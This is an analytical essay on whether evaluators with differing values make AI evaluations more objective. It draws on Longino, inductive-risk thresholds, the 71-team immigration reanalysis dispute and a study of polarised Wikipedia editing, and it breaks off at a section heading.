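# Diversity of value commitments as a source of objectivity in AI evaluation

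## Why people with different values might evaluate AI more objectively

An AI evaluation is a test or series of tests of what an AI system can do and how much harm it could cause. Developers evaluate their models before release, some governments run their own tests, and outside organisations check some of the results. These evaluators differ in their politics, how much risk they think a society should accept, and what they hope AI will be used for.

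Most philosophers of science who write about the value-free ideal now reject it, although it still has defenders. The ideal is the familiar view that differences in values contaminate evaluation, and that an objective evaluator sets them aside and reports what the data show. In its usual form, as Koskinen explains in *Values and Objectivity*, a survey of the debate, moral, social and political values may guide the choice of a research question and the use of the answer, but not the gathering of evidence or the acceptance or rejection of hypotheses.

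The philosopher Helen Longino developed an influential social account of objectivity, in which objectivity belongs to a community rather than to a person. A community is more objective the more effectively its members can criticise one another. Value commitments are the moral, political or social aims that can affect what people study, how they study it and how much evidence they ask for. If Longino is right, differences in these commitments can help to correct errors, and an evaluation team whose members want different things from AI may reach sounder verdicts than an equally skilled team whose members want the same things.

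### From data to conclusion

A hypothesis always goes beyond the data that support it. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), points out that the two often differ in kind, since the data may be correlations while the hypothesis is about causes. Connecting them takes a background assumption as well as logic, and with a different assumption the same data can support a different hypothesis. Longino's example in *How Values Can Be Good for Science* is a correlation between exposure to a hormone and some behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only for someone who assumes that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur, and are not merely by-products of them.

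AI testing has close parallels. A tester may conclude from a model's high score on biology questions that it could help an amateur make a biological weapon. That follows only if such knowledge is a large part of what the amateur lacks, and laboratory skill or materials might matter more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for a treaty, cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), which discusses workshops that the European Commission's AI Office convened, therefore argues that an informative evaluation has to consider the whole pathway from the model to the harm.

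Values could affect how evaluators interpret a score. An evaluator who fears mass-casualty attacks above everything may readily treat a high score as a sign of danger, because missing a real danger seems much worse than raising a false alarm. Someone who cares most about open access to science may just as readily assume that textbook knowledge adds nothing to what a library offers. Neither has to be dishonest, or even aware of making an assumption. Longino calls background assumptions the vehicles by which social values can enter scientific judgement, and notes that scientists mostly presume them without stating them.

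Evaluators can recheck a calculation alone, but it is much harder for them to find an assumption they do not know they are making. Colleagues who share the assumption tend to miss it too. A critic with different values has a motive to ask what justifies it. The critic's values need not be better, as long as they make the assumption seem less obvious.

Longino adds two qualifications. First, a community with excellent habits of criticism can still reinforce the assumptions all its members share, since those survive every round of argument, so it also needs criticism from outside. Second, exposing an assumption does not refute it. People may keep an assumption that lacks firm support as long as it does not conflict with data, values or goals they accept, but they have to admit that it is contingent and lower their confidence accordingly. For the biology test, that would mean reporting the score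 only as a measure of knowledge until somebody has compared amateurs who have the model with amateurs who do not.

### Four conditions for criticism that changes something

Longino calls criticism transformative when it can change what a community believes or does, because the community has to respond to it. Four conditions make such criticism possible.

The community needs recognised public venues where people can challenge evidence, methods and reasoning. A developer can provide one by publishing its test questions and scoring rules with a safety report and hosting outsiders' objections beside them.

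Objective evaluation also needs uptake. People have to change their beliefs and practices over time in response to criticism, not just tolerate it, and critics have to answer the replies they get. If a reviewer shows that an automated scorer mistook evasive answers for refusals, uptake means the developer rescores the test and corrects the published figure.

Critics and the people they criticize need shared standards to engage with each other's arguments. The complaint that a safety test used too few prompts has force only if both sides accept some rule about how many are enough. People can also criticize a standard, but only while they accept others.

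The remaining condition, tempered equality, is that consensus should come from argument that includes all relevant perspectives, not from political or economic power. The equality is "tempered" because training and past record may still count. But if a contract tester demonstrates that a safeguard fails, the demonstration should carry as much weight as it would coming from the company's head of safety.

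Only a little evidence exists on how far AI safety research meets these conditions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) coded ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside red-team study of its central claim (red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm). Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations, so most showed the candor that the value-free ideal asks of researchers, but the outside checking that matters to Longino was missing. The sample is small, only one person coded it, and the confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification extends up to 27.8%.

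### Which harms, and what counts as one

Values affect at least four decisions in an AI evaluation: which harms the testers look for, how they define a harm, how much danger they require before they act, and when they stop testing.

The list of harms is the most visible of these. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities of its models the company tracks as possible sources of severe harm. The first version, from late 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The April 2025 revision, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), had three tracked areas and no longer included persuasion. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described a sharper focus on "the specific risks that matter most". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger now had to be plausible,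 measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible to be tracked.

That rule is defensible, but it doesn't follow from any measurement. Someone worried mainly about the integrity of elections could ask why a slow and diffuse harm should drop off the list, and why harms must be "measurable" at all, since that condition excludes the ones testers are bad at measuring. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Evaluators with different politics will often disagree about who should be responsible for such a harm.

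Definitions are less conspicuous but can matter as much. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, stresses that a model's harm rate also depends on how testers try to elicit harm, whom they imagine as the attacker and how they score responses. A stricter judge who flags borderline answers will report a higher rate for the same model. The unit of counting matters too. When the developer Anthropic tested its early model Claude 2 on 328 prompts, it reported four on which the model gave a response more harmful than a reference refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Kaur notes that readers cannot tell from the report how many of those were harmful. The count of prompts is enough for someone who wants to know whether a prompt can ever elicit a harmful response, but someone who cares about how often users receive harmful text needs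 the count of responses.

### How much danger justifies acting

Setting the danger threshold involves inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Evidence never settles a claim completely, so whoever decides that there is enough of it accepts some chance of error. How much chance is tolerable depends on how bad each error would be. This argument has done the most to discredit the value-free ideal.

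The simplest case has two errors. Holding back a safe model is a false alarm; let its cost be 1. Releasing a dangerous model is a missed danger, with a cost of C. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing and that holding the model back does avert the danger. If the probability of danger is p, holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1 and releasing has an expected cost of p × C. Holding back is the cheaper course when pC > 1 − p, which rearranges to

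p > 1/(1 + C).

Now let three evaluators study the same test results and agree that the probability of danger is 5%. They differ only about C.

| Cost of a missed danger (C) | Act if probability exceeds | Expected cost of holding back | Expected cost of releasing | Verdict at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.95 | 0.05 | Release |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.95 | 0.50 | Release |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.95 | 5.00 | Hold back |

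The verdict changes at C = 19. Nobody in this example has misread the data, so arguing further about it would not help. They need to discuss how bad the missed danger and the delay would each be, and who would bear the consequences.

Evaluators can also reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about the evidence. Suppose two evaluators both set C at 10, so that both would act above 9.1%, but one puts the probability at 5% and the other at 20%. More testing could resolve their disagreement. Testing cannot change anyone's C, but it can lead evaluators with different values of C to the same decision. All three evaluators in the table choose the same action if the probability falls below 0.99% or rises above 50%. Readers who disagree with an evaluation report can better tell whether they disagree about the evidence or about C if the report gives the probability and the assumed C separately,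 rather than only a verdict.

People in the field disagree about how much weight to give the error of wrongly judging a model safe. Navaie gives it great weight, arguing that safety claims should need stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe and harder to reverse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument that a model's protections are adequate, warns that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no purpose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a related dispute over the burden of proof. Righetti recommends tests whose results would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, whereas Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence that it is safe. When the evidence is weak, the conclusion depends on which of these two rules is used.

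A single number for C is a simplification. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which discusses decision thresholds in areas such as criminal justice, notes that the two kinds of error harm different people, and that decision-makers may also be averse to risk or give extra weight to those who are worse off. Inductive risk also arises outside decisions about releasing a model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which the predictions scored poorly. Wrongly concluding that lives are unpredictable could make social policy less effective, while the opposite error could inflate hopes for government by algorithm.

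The same cost ratio, C, also determines when testing can stop. Kaur asks how many independent prompts a model must answer without producing harmful output before its release is justified. The tester compares a model that produces harm at a given rate with one that does so half as often, and starts by thinking the two equally likely. If the higher rate is 1%, a tester with C = 10 can stop after 458 clean prompts, while one with C = 100 needs 915. If it is 0.1%, they need 4,602 and 9,204, but the largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A developer that says it has tested enough has therefore made a judgement about C, whether or not it specified a value.

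In *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) defend value-free science by appealing to the reliability of its methods, and they reject the claim that a threshold for evidence must be arbitrary without social values. As in the table, evaluators could keep evidence separate from values by reporting 5% and leaving whoever is responsible for the release to supply C. This is good practice, but it doesn't remove values from the earlier choices, because someone has to pick the harms, the scoring rule and the stopping point before there is any 5% to report.

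### What disagreement adds

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) extend Longino's ideas about scientific communities to AI, drawing on psychology and organisational research as well as feminist philosophy of science. They criticise what they call perspectival homogenization, which happens when part of an AI system's development suppresses relevant disagreement without good reason. One of their examples is majority voting among raters, the people who judge a model's outputs.

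They describe several benefits lost through such suppression, including wider knowledge. People with different backgrounds bring different facts and problem-solving habits, so their errors are less likely to coincide. In one example, an evaluator spots a privacy risk that everyone else misses, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with the model's output. If the evaluators work in isolation and their scores are averaged, her warning looks like an outlier.

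Disagreement also brings closer scrutiny. People search harder for evidence when they have a position to defend, and they inspect an opponent's case more carefully than their own. One-sided reasoning, though a flaw in someone reasoning alone, can therefore help a group that includes both sides. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite findings that groups whose members disagree do better on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule.

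A third benefit is that disagreement prompts people to give reasons. Someone who denies a colleague's claim expects a justification and owes one in return, so both share more of their evidence. In most rating tasks, raters give only a score. Fazelpour and Fleisher propose that raters also explain their judgements, possibly in reply to a dissenting view. Others could then discount a score that rests on a fallacy.

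Finally, disagreement about the facts is evidence about reliability. If a trusted collaborator is much less sure than I am that a classifier works, I have reason to be less sure, even before I hear why. But when two evaluators disagree because they differ on how bad an error would be, as in the inductive-risk example, their disagreement is not evidence about whether the test is reliable. This is another reason to ask evaluators for the grounds of their judgements.

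Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that diversity among evaluators can help even when a task isn't subjective. AI researchers commonly assume that it helps only with subjective tasks such as rating offensiveness, and treat disagreement elsewhere as noise around a right answer. But medical experts disagree in informative ways when they label clinical data, and red-teaming for biological threats, which sounds like a simple search for vulnerabilities, requires technical knowledge, a sense of context and a realistic picture of the attacker. Even if a complex or uncertain task has a right answer, argument may make it easier to find. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect smaller gains on routine tasks, and they concede that diverse groups have more friction and take more time. Their paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment on AI evaluation, so it gives reasons to expect these benefits but doesn't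 measure them.

### Different values and other differences

Much of what Fazelpour and Fleisher describe does not require a difference in values. The evaluator who saw the privacy risk had expertise the others lacked, and she might have agreed with them on every moral question. Evidence that mixed expertise helps a team therefore does not support the claim that mixed values help too.

Demographic group is an imperfect guide to a person's values and experience. Two women of the same age and nationality can disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be, while people from different groups can agree. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe a standpoint as the understanding that people may gain when they reflect together on an oppression and resist it. Members of the oppressed group are more likely to gain this understanding, but membership alone does not provide it, and outsiders can sometimes acquire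 it. Recruiting raters by demographic category can therefore give a project's organizers false confidence about whose perspectives they have included. Still, Longino regards the exclusion of women and some racial minorities from science as a failure of knowledge as well as an injustice, and that exclusion may well remove values and experience that nobody else would supply.

Evaluators with the same aims can get different results because they use different methods. One team may run a fixed list of prompts, while another uses a skilled attacker who adapts to each reply. Agreement between the two teams is stronger evidence because their methods have different weaknesses.

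People most often confuse values with interests. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, distinguishes them using the example of a laboratory scientist whose funding depends on certain results. Her wish for those results is one possible source of bias, and her convictions about what makes a life good are another. In AI evaluation, an employee whose shares gain from a release and a consultant who hopes for another contract both have an interest in a favourable verdict. A colleague who believes that AI will cure diseases, and who would lose nothing if the model failed, has a value commitment. Disclosure and financial independence help with bias from interests but do little about bias from values, which calls for a critic who holds a different view. Longino thinks differences in values matter most, though critics object that her account must then welcome odious values too.

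### Freedman's objection

Freedman accepts much of Longino's case, including the idea that values shape observation and inference. She objects that the objectivity a diverse community achieves amounts to agreement among peers. A hypothesis that survives criticism from many points of view has met the community's standards, but communities have often agreed on theories that turned out to be false. A group's make-up doesn't guarantee that its standards are sound, so a hypothesis it accepts may still be false.

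Longino answers that the world limits which standards work, since reading tea leaves does not cure hunger and a community with bad standards will eventually find that its theories fail. Freedman replies that Longino assumes this realism without arguing for it. She concludes that Longino secures objectivity only in the partial sense of agreement, and that the real value of diversity is political, in that it makes science answerable to a broader range of human needs.

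The best reply is that diverse groups are more likely to notice unwarranted assumptions, even if they aren't guaranteed to. Longino herself says that social criticism offers no guarantees. It can still be useful, just as a second medical opinion is useful even though both doctors can be wrong. Koskinen's account of objectivity could replace the guarantee with a standard of reduced risk. On this account, to call a result objective is to say that people can safely rely on it because someone has effectively reduced the important risks of error that come from human failings. Unnoticed assumptions are one such risk. Freedman grants that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to include someone who will notice an unwarranted assumption, which implies that diversity has some value for knowledge.

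I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, but "better odds" is still a plausible generalisation and not a measured effect.

Its worth depends on how often critics with different values catch errors that other people miss, and on whether anyone acts on what they find. The reply also relies on events to expose mistakes, which AI testing does not always allow. Bad medical advice from a chatbot will sooner or later show up in complaints and injuries, but very rare harms may go undetected until the damage is done. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs in fewer than about 1.4 of every 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean results cannot double the odds that the system is safe. Evaluators with opposed values may still find a bad assumption in such a case, but their agreement would then be most of the available evidence, and Freedman's objection is strongest there.

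## Seventy-one research teams, one dataset and a dispute about political bias

The social account of objectivity assumes that values can affect the results of research as well as the choice of topic. This is hard to check, because researchers with different politics tend to study different questions with different data. Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke removed both differences by giving 71 research teams the same survey data and asking them all whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. In 2022 they reported that the researchers' characteristics did not explain why their answers differed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the results and concluded that political views had shifted the answers. Within six months Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl had reanalysed that work and no longer found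 the effect.

### One question, 1,253 answers

The 158 researchers, most of them sociologists or political scientists, first said whether their country should relax or toughen its immigration laws. On a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (relaxed), nearly half chose 5 or 6, 7.7% chose 1 or 2, and nobody chose 0. They also said whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes. *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports almost no correlation between the two answers (−0.08). The first question therefore seems to have measured a value commitment, separate from what the researchers thought was true.

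Each team then reproduced an earlier study of 17 European countries, which had found no effect, and extended it however they thought best. The organisers supplied surveys from 1985 to 2016 and several measures of immigration. The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models, a median of 12 per team.

To make the models comparable, the organisers converted each result into the change in the probability that a person supports government social programmes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Breznau and Borjas report in *Yes, Science Has a Political Bias Problem* that more than half of the models showed no clear effect, while a quarter showed a fall in support and 17% a rise. An increase in the immigrant share from 10% to 11% would lower support by about seven percentage points at the 10th percentile of the estimates and raise it by about five at the 90th.

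### The case for bias

Borjas and Breznau counted a team as pro-immigration if more than half its members had chosen 5 or 6. Because so few researchers wanted tougher laws, one member who had chosen 1 or 2 was usually enough for a team to count as anti-immigration.

| Team type | Teams | Average effect, unadjusted | Difference from moderate teams, adjusted | Average referee score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
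| Pro-immigration | 31 | 0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – | 0.35 |
| Anti-immigration | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | 0.03 |

The unadjusted gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams is small, at 0.033. It grows to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, after adjusting for team size, statistical skill, experience of the topic and academic discipline. Nearly all of the growth comes from the adjustment for discipline. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.15, so even after adjustment the effect could be slight or very large.

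Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five decisions about design:

- whether to combine attitudes to several programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or as a flow (net arrivals)
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the grouping of respondents by country and year
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

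None of these mattered much alone, but their combinations did. The teams used 58 combinations, and for each one Borjas and Breznau calculated the average effect across all the models that used it. The average was 0.058 higher for the combinations pro-immigration teams chose than for those anti-immigration teams chose, which is 68% of the 0.085 gap. The share falls to 54% with a different measure of a team's views. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest averages, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest.

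That calculation may overstate the influence of the five decisions, which could account for less than two-thirds of the gap. If only one team used a combination, the combination's "average effect" is that team's own average result, which also reflects everything else the team did. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, this may have happened often.

Nobody recorded how the teams arrived at their designs. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers have limited time and stop looking for alternatives once they find a result that makes an appealing story. They do not allege that anyone cheated. They also warn that AI could make it much easier for someone who wants a particular answer to search through designs until one gives it.

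The referee scores come from the participants, four or five of whom graded a description of each model without knowing whose it was or what result it had produced. Moderate teams scored highest and pro-immigration teams lowest, even though the pro-immigration teams had more statistical skill than the anti-immigration teams. Favouritism probably doesn't explain this, because the referees as a group leaned pro-immigration. But they may just have preferred conventional designs, and Borjas and Breznau concede that an unconventional design may be closer to the truth.

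### How the first analysis could miss an effect

The 2022 analysis had included the researchers' views in a regression with a long list of their design choices, and the views made no significant difference. Borjas objected that this was the wrong test if views influenced the choices.

Suppose, for example, that measuring immigration as a stock gives an effect of +0.05 and measuring it as a flow gives −0.05. Pro-immigration teams use the stock 80% of the time, and anti-immigration teams use it 20%. The average result will be +0.03 for the first group and −0.03 for the second. Yet any two teams that use the same measure get the same answer, whatever their politics. A regression that includes both the measure and the teams' views will therefore attribute the whole gap of 0.06 to the measure and none of it to the views.

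Controlling for design therefore shows whether views matter among teams that use the same methods, but not whether they matter overall, because it removes any effect views have through the choice of methods. Researchers studying AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake. If cautious evaluators wrote tougher prompts and scored the answers more strictly, controlling for prompts and scoring would make their caution look irrelevant to the harm rates they reported.

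Borjas was right on this point of logic, but it does not follow that the researchers' political views caused their choices of method. Nobody assigned those views at random, so something else, such as training, could have influenced both their politics and their methods. Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline for this reason, and the later dispute is largely about that adjustment.

### Four teams in categories of their own

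Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the published numbers and then showed how much they depended on a few decisions. The most important was how Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines. Many teams mixed several disciplines, so Borjas and Breznau created categories to describe the mixtures. Four teams were each the only one in their category.

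A regression that adjusts for discipline in this way compares teams within a category, so the results of a team that is alone in its category cannot affect the estimated influence of political views. The four teams' 80 estimates ran against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines so that these teams counted, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also lost significance when they returned to the outcome measure and weighting that Breznau and his colleagues had used in 2022.

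*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes the comment at length, describes a further objection. Statisticians call it suppression when an association is close to zero before adjustment and significant afterwards. Auspurg and Brüderl argue that suppression is rare and often means that the model is wrong, unless there is a theoretical reason to expect it. Borjas and Breznau justified adjusting for discipline by saying that it may shape both a researcher's politics and their methods, but that doesn't explain why the adjustment should make the gap bigger. For that to happen, the disciplines with more pro-immigration researchers would have to use methods that tend to give more negative estimates, which is possible but needs an argument.

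Auspurg and Brüderl then ran 84 versions of the analysis, varying the controls, the coding of disciplines and the weights. Views had no significant effect in 81 of them. The three exceptions were Borjas and Breznau's preferred version and two close variants of it.

Borjas and Breznau had run a similar exercise with 883 versions and found an effect in 88.2% of them, using a looser threshold for significance (p < 0.10). The results of the two exercises can differ sharply because each depends on which versions its designers consider reasonable. Borjas and Breznau combined the choices in their own tables, whereas Auspurg and Brüderl deliberately varied the ones they distrusted. All 883 versions also reuse the results of the same 71 teams, so they are not 883 separate pieces of evidence.

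### The reply

In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) rejected the comment and saw no need to correct their conclusions. Some of their main points are stronger than others.

They call the claim of a coding error "simply false". Whether it is false depends partly on what counts as an error. Their regressions include all 1,253 estimates and their supplement describes the discipline categories, so they did not secretly delete four teams. A preprint of the comment, *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, stated that the teams' data "were excluded". The version in the Institute for Replication's discussion series has "effectively excluded", which is more accurate. But a coding decision can be deliberate and fully disclosed and still determine the result. The word "error" distracts from the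 more important question of whether the effect holds under other sensible codings.

They also point out that they had already acknowledged the limits of a small sample and of data that other people had collected for another purpose. In the paper, they did call their evidence exploratory and warn that nine anti-immigration teams were too few for a reliable estimate. But they also described the effect as robust across model specifications, and that is the claim Auspurg and Brüderl contest.

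In a preprint of the reply dated 23 June 2026, Breznau and Borjas go further and suggest that their critics may be biased. They write that Auspurg and Brüderl have rechecked more than ten studies and found problems in every one. If half of all studies were fragile and the pair had picked ten at random, all ten would fail about once in a thousand tries. But people who recheck studies tend to choose results that already look doubtful rather than pick at random, so a run of failures is unsurprising. Auspurg and Brüderl's record on other studies also cannot show how the disciplines of four teams should be coded.

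Both sides accept that the published numbers are reproducible, but they disagree about whether the coding was a mistake and whether the comment gives any reason to revise the conclusion. On balance, Auspurg and Brüderl have the stronger argument, because an effect that depends on how the analyst classifies four of the 71 teams is weak evidence that political values shifted the results. Their reanalysis doesn't show that values had no influence, though, since a sample with nine anti-immigration teams could easily miss a moderate effect.

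### Teams that never had to answer one another

Even if the original finding were secure, it would support only half of Longino's case, that values bias results. The teams worked independently, so the experiment can't test the other half, that criticism between people with different values corrects the bias.

An article from Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes diversity of viewpoint in universities, presented the study as substantial evidence for adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree work together, though it noted that Borjas and Breznau had not said so themselves. Opponents working together might well have caught choices of analysis that suited each other's views, but they might also have compromised or deferred to whoever knew the most statistics. At least two of the three-person teams had one member who wanted tougher immigration laws and two who wanted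 looser ones, but two teams are far too few to show which of these happens.

The blind grading was the closest thing to criticism between teams, and it suggests that researchers can recognise an unusual design without seeing its result. But Borjas and Breznau used the grades to measure the quality of designs, and did not compare any team's work before and after criticism.

### The exchange as a case of criticism

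We can learn more about criticism from the argument over the experiment than from the experiment itself. The argument began well. Breznau and his colleagues had posted their data, and Borjas used them to challenge the assumption, behind the 2022 conclusion, that design choices could be treated as separate from political views. Breznau accepted the challenge and co-wrote a paper that contradicted his earlier finding. Borjas and Breznau also found that the original dataset gave the wrong size for two teams. Breznau checked the source files, confirmed the mistake and corrected it. His response to the criticism is uptake in Longino's sense, even if the new conclusion turns out to be wrong.

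It is less clear that a difference in values produced the challenge. Smith (2026), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, describes Borjas as the right's favourite immigration economist, and someone with those politics might be quicker to suspect bias in a group of researchers who mostly favour immigration. But economists also learn to worry about controlling for variables that are effects of the thing under study, so Borjas's expertise alone could explain what he noticed.

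The second round went worse. The Institute for Replication published the comment and the reply as consecutive papers, so the critics had a public venue and got an answer. The two sides also shared enough standards to agree on the arithmetic. But they had no agreed rule for deciding which versions of the analysis were reasonable, and the comment did not change the published conclusion. The source files could settle the question of team sizes, but no file records the correct way to group a team of mixed disciplines.

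The dispute then turned to motives. Breznau and Borjas questioned their critics' record, while Smith treated the comment as decisive and inferred that Borjas simply wants to conclude that immigration is bad. That explanation fits Breznau poorly, since he had already published the opposite result. Suspecting someone's motives can be a good reason to check their analysis, but it can't replace that check.

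The criticism that stems most from a difference in values came from a reader commenting on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. Borjas and Breznau treat the finding that immigration raises support for social programmes as the one a pro-immigration researcher would welcome. The reader pointed out that libertarian friends favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for the welfare state, while many academics on the left would hope for the reverse. If the researchers in the experiment were divided in the same way, any biases among the pro-immigration teams could have run in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average.

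## Political opponents editing Wikipedia, and forecasters divided over AI risk

The teams in the immigration experiment never had to answer one another. Wikipedia's editors often do, because each topic has a single article and almost anyone who dislikes a sentence can change it. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) found in *The wisdom of polarized crowds* that articles were modestly better when liberals and conservatives worked on them together. The Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people with opposed views of AI risk to argue for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Their views were almost as far apart at the end as at the start.

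### Working out an editor's politics

Shi and colleagues took the edit history of English Wikipedia up to December 2016 and used the site's own categories to label about 21,000 political articles as liberal or conservative. They then scored each editor by the amount of text the editor had contributed to each group. An earlier version of the paper, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017), *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, gives the formula. If someone contributed K bytes to political articles, X of them to conservative ones, the estimated probability of contributing to a conservative article is

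p = (X + a)/(K + a + b),

where a and b are constants that keep the estimate near neutral until the editor has written a good deal. The last step stretches p onto a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative). Suppose a and b are both 1,000. An editor who has added 100 bytes, all to conservative articles, scores only 0.05, while one who has added 20,000 scores 0.91.

A team's polarisation is the variance of its members' scores, which is their average squared distance from the team's mean. A team of moderates has a variance near zero, and so does a team of equally committed conservatives. Adding opponents raises the variance, but so does mixing partisans of one side with neutral editors. If a tenth of a team scores −1 and everyone else scores 0, the variance is 0.09, which is above the average of 0.074 for all articles. Shi and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting for how far each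 team's mean was from zero.

The score is a rough guide to an editor's values, since people also write about movements they dislike. In a survey of editors, the correlation between the score and the party supported was 0.35 among 28 American respondents. In a second survey, 41 Americans reported how liberal or conservative they were, and the correlation with the score was 0.25. The score also reflects expertise as well as values. Someone who has written 20,000 bytes on American conservatism probably knows a lot about it, so a "polarised" team may simply know more.

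### The size of the gain

Editors have graded too few articles by hand for a study of this size, so Shi and colleagues used an algorithm that Wikimedia's researchers had trained on graded articles. It uses only an article's content to assign one of six grades, from "stub" to "featured article". The grade is right 62.9% of the time and within one grade of the right one 90.7% of the time.

More polarised teams wrote better articles in all three subject areas, after adjusting for article length, the numbers of edits and editors, the editors' experience and the team's average political leaning.

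| Subject | Odds ratio, one unit of polarisation | Increase in odds, one standard deviation | Editors with a political score | Average polarisation: stubs | Average polarisation: featured articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 18.88 | 15% | 26% | 0.042 | 0.102 |
| Social issues | 2.06 | 4% | 1.5% | 0.066 | 0.093 |
| Science | 1.79 | 3% | 4.3% | 0.060 | 0.090 |

The odds ratio for politics means that one more unit of polarisation multiplies the odds of a higher grade by almost 19, but a whole unit is more than the difference between any two teams. According to the supplement by Shi and colleagues, polarisation runs from 0 to 0.82 and has a standard deviation of only 0.048. An increase of one standard deviation raises the odds of a higher grade by about 15% for political articles and by 3% or 4% for the others.

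The averages for political articles also level off, rising from 0.042 for stubs to 0.102 for the fourth of the six grades, with the top two grades no higher. Polarisation therefore helps to distinguish thin articles from decent ones, but it doesn't help to identify the best.

The results for social issues and science are based on few editors, because most people who edit those articles have never edited a political one and so have no score. When Shi and colleagues used only editors who had worked on both politics and science, the estimates for polarisation changed by less than 4%.

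They also tried a different score, which gave less weight to political articles that attract editors from both sides. Polarisation was still associated with higher quality, but the original association between one-sided teams and worse articles disappeared. The evidence that mixed teams do well is therefore stronger than the evidence that one-sided teams do badly.

### Arguments on the talk pages

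Every Wikipedia article has a talk page where editors argue about changes. The most polarised third of teams covered a 5.6% narrower range of subjects there than the least polarised third, as measured by word meanings, but used a 23.4% more varied vocabulary. More polarised teams also argued at greater length, and an automated harassment detector rated their comments as less toxic. They appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, especially the requirement of a neutral point of view and the ban on original research.

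Editors gave similar accounts in the survey. One recalled an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality and admitted that it had improved the article. Another described a dispute about the meaning of "refugee" that ended with arguments "that would convince an impartial observer". The more bitter conflicts involved a lone editor trying to correct an article that a like-minded group controlled, and these often ended in bans.

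Shi and colleagues give Wikipedia's rules much of the credit for polarised teams' better work, but their own estimates only weakly support this. In the University of Chicago's *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, co-author James Evans warns that a community without such rules can become toxic, with shorter conversations and lower quality. The team's model divides the link between polarisation and quality into five routes, which total 0.624 in the model's units. The narrower focus of debate contributed 0.230, the calmer tone 0.136, the volume of debate 0.125 and the wider vocabulary 0.098. Citing rules contributed 0.035, less than 6% of the total.

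Rules can matter even when nobody cites them, because an editor who expects a challenge will look for a source before writing. But the study could not test this, because all the articles came under the same site-wide policies and there was no comparison group of opponents editing without them.

### Whether opposition made the articles better

Editors choose which articles to work on, so a good article on a famous subject may attract editors from both sides without owing its quality to that mix. Ronald Reagan's page, for instance, draws editors from across the political spectrum because so many people care about him. Adjusting for article length and the number of editors reduces this problem, but can't account for everything that makes a subject both popular and easy to write about well.

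Editors who choose to work with political opponents may also be unusually patient, and Shi and colleagues accept that opponents assigned at random might do no better than a like-minded team. They argue that extreme self-selection is less likely on Wikipedia because it is close to a monopoly, so anyone who wants to influence what the public reads about climate change has to deal with the editors already there. However, an editor who is tired of arguing can still write about something else.

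The measure of quality is also Wikipedia's own. Co-author Misha Teplitskiy told Nautilus, in *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, that a good article by these criteria is readable, comprehensive and well sourced. An article whose editors have made each other supply citations will score highly and may well be more accurate, but nobody checked the facts. Freedman's objection applies here because an article can meet a community's standards and still be wrong.

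The gain was largest for political articles. Either differences in editors' political values or their knowledge of politics could explain this, since both might help most with political subjects. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to assign editors with equal knowledge and different politics to the same pages.

### Eight weeks of argument about catastrophe

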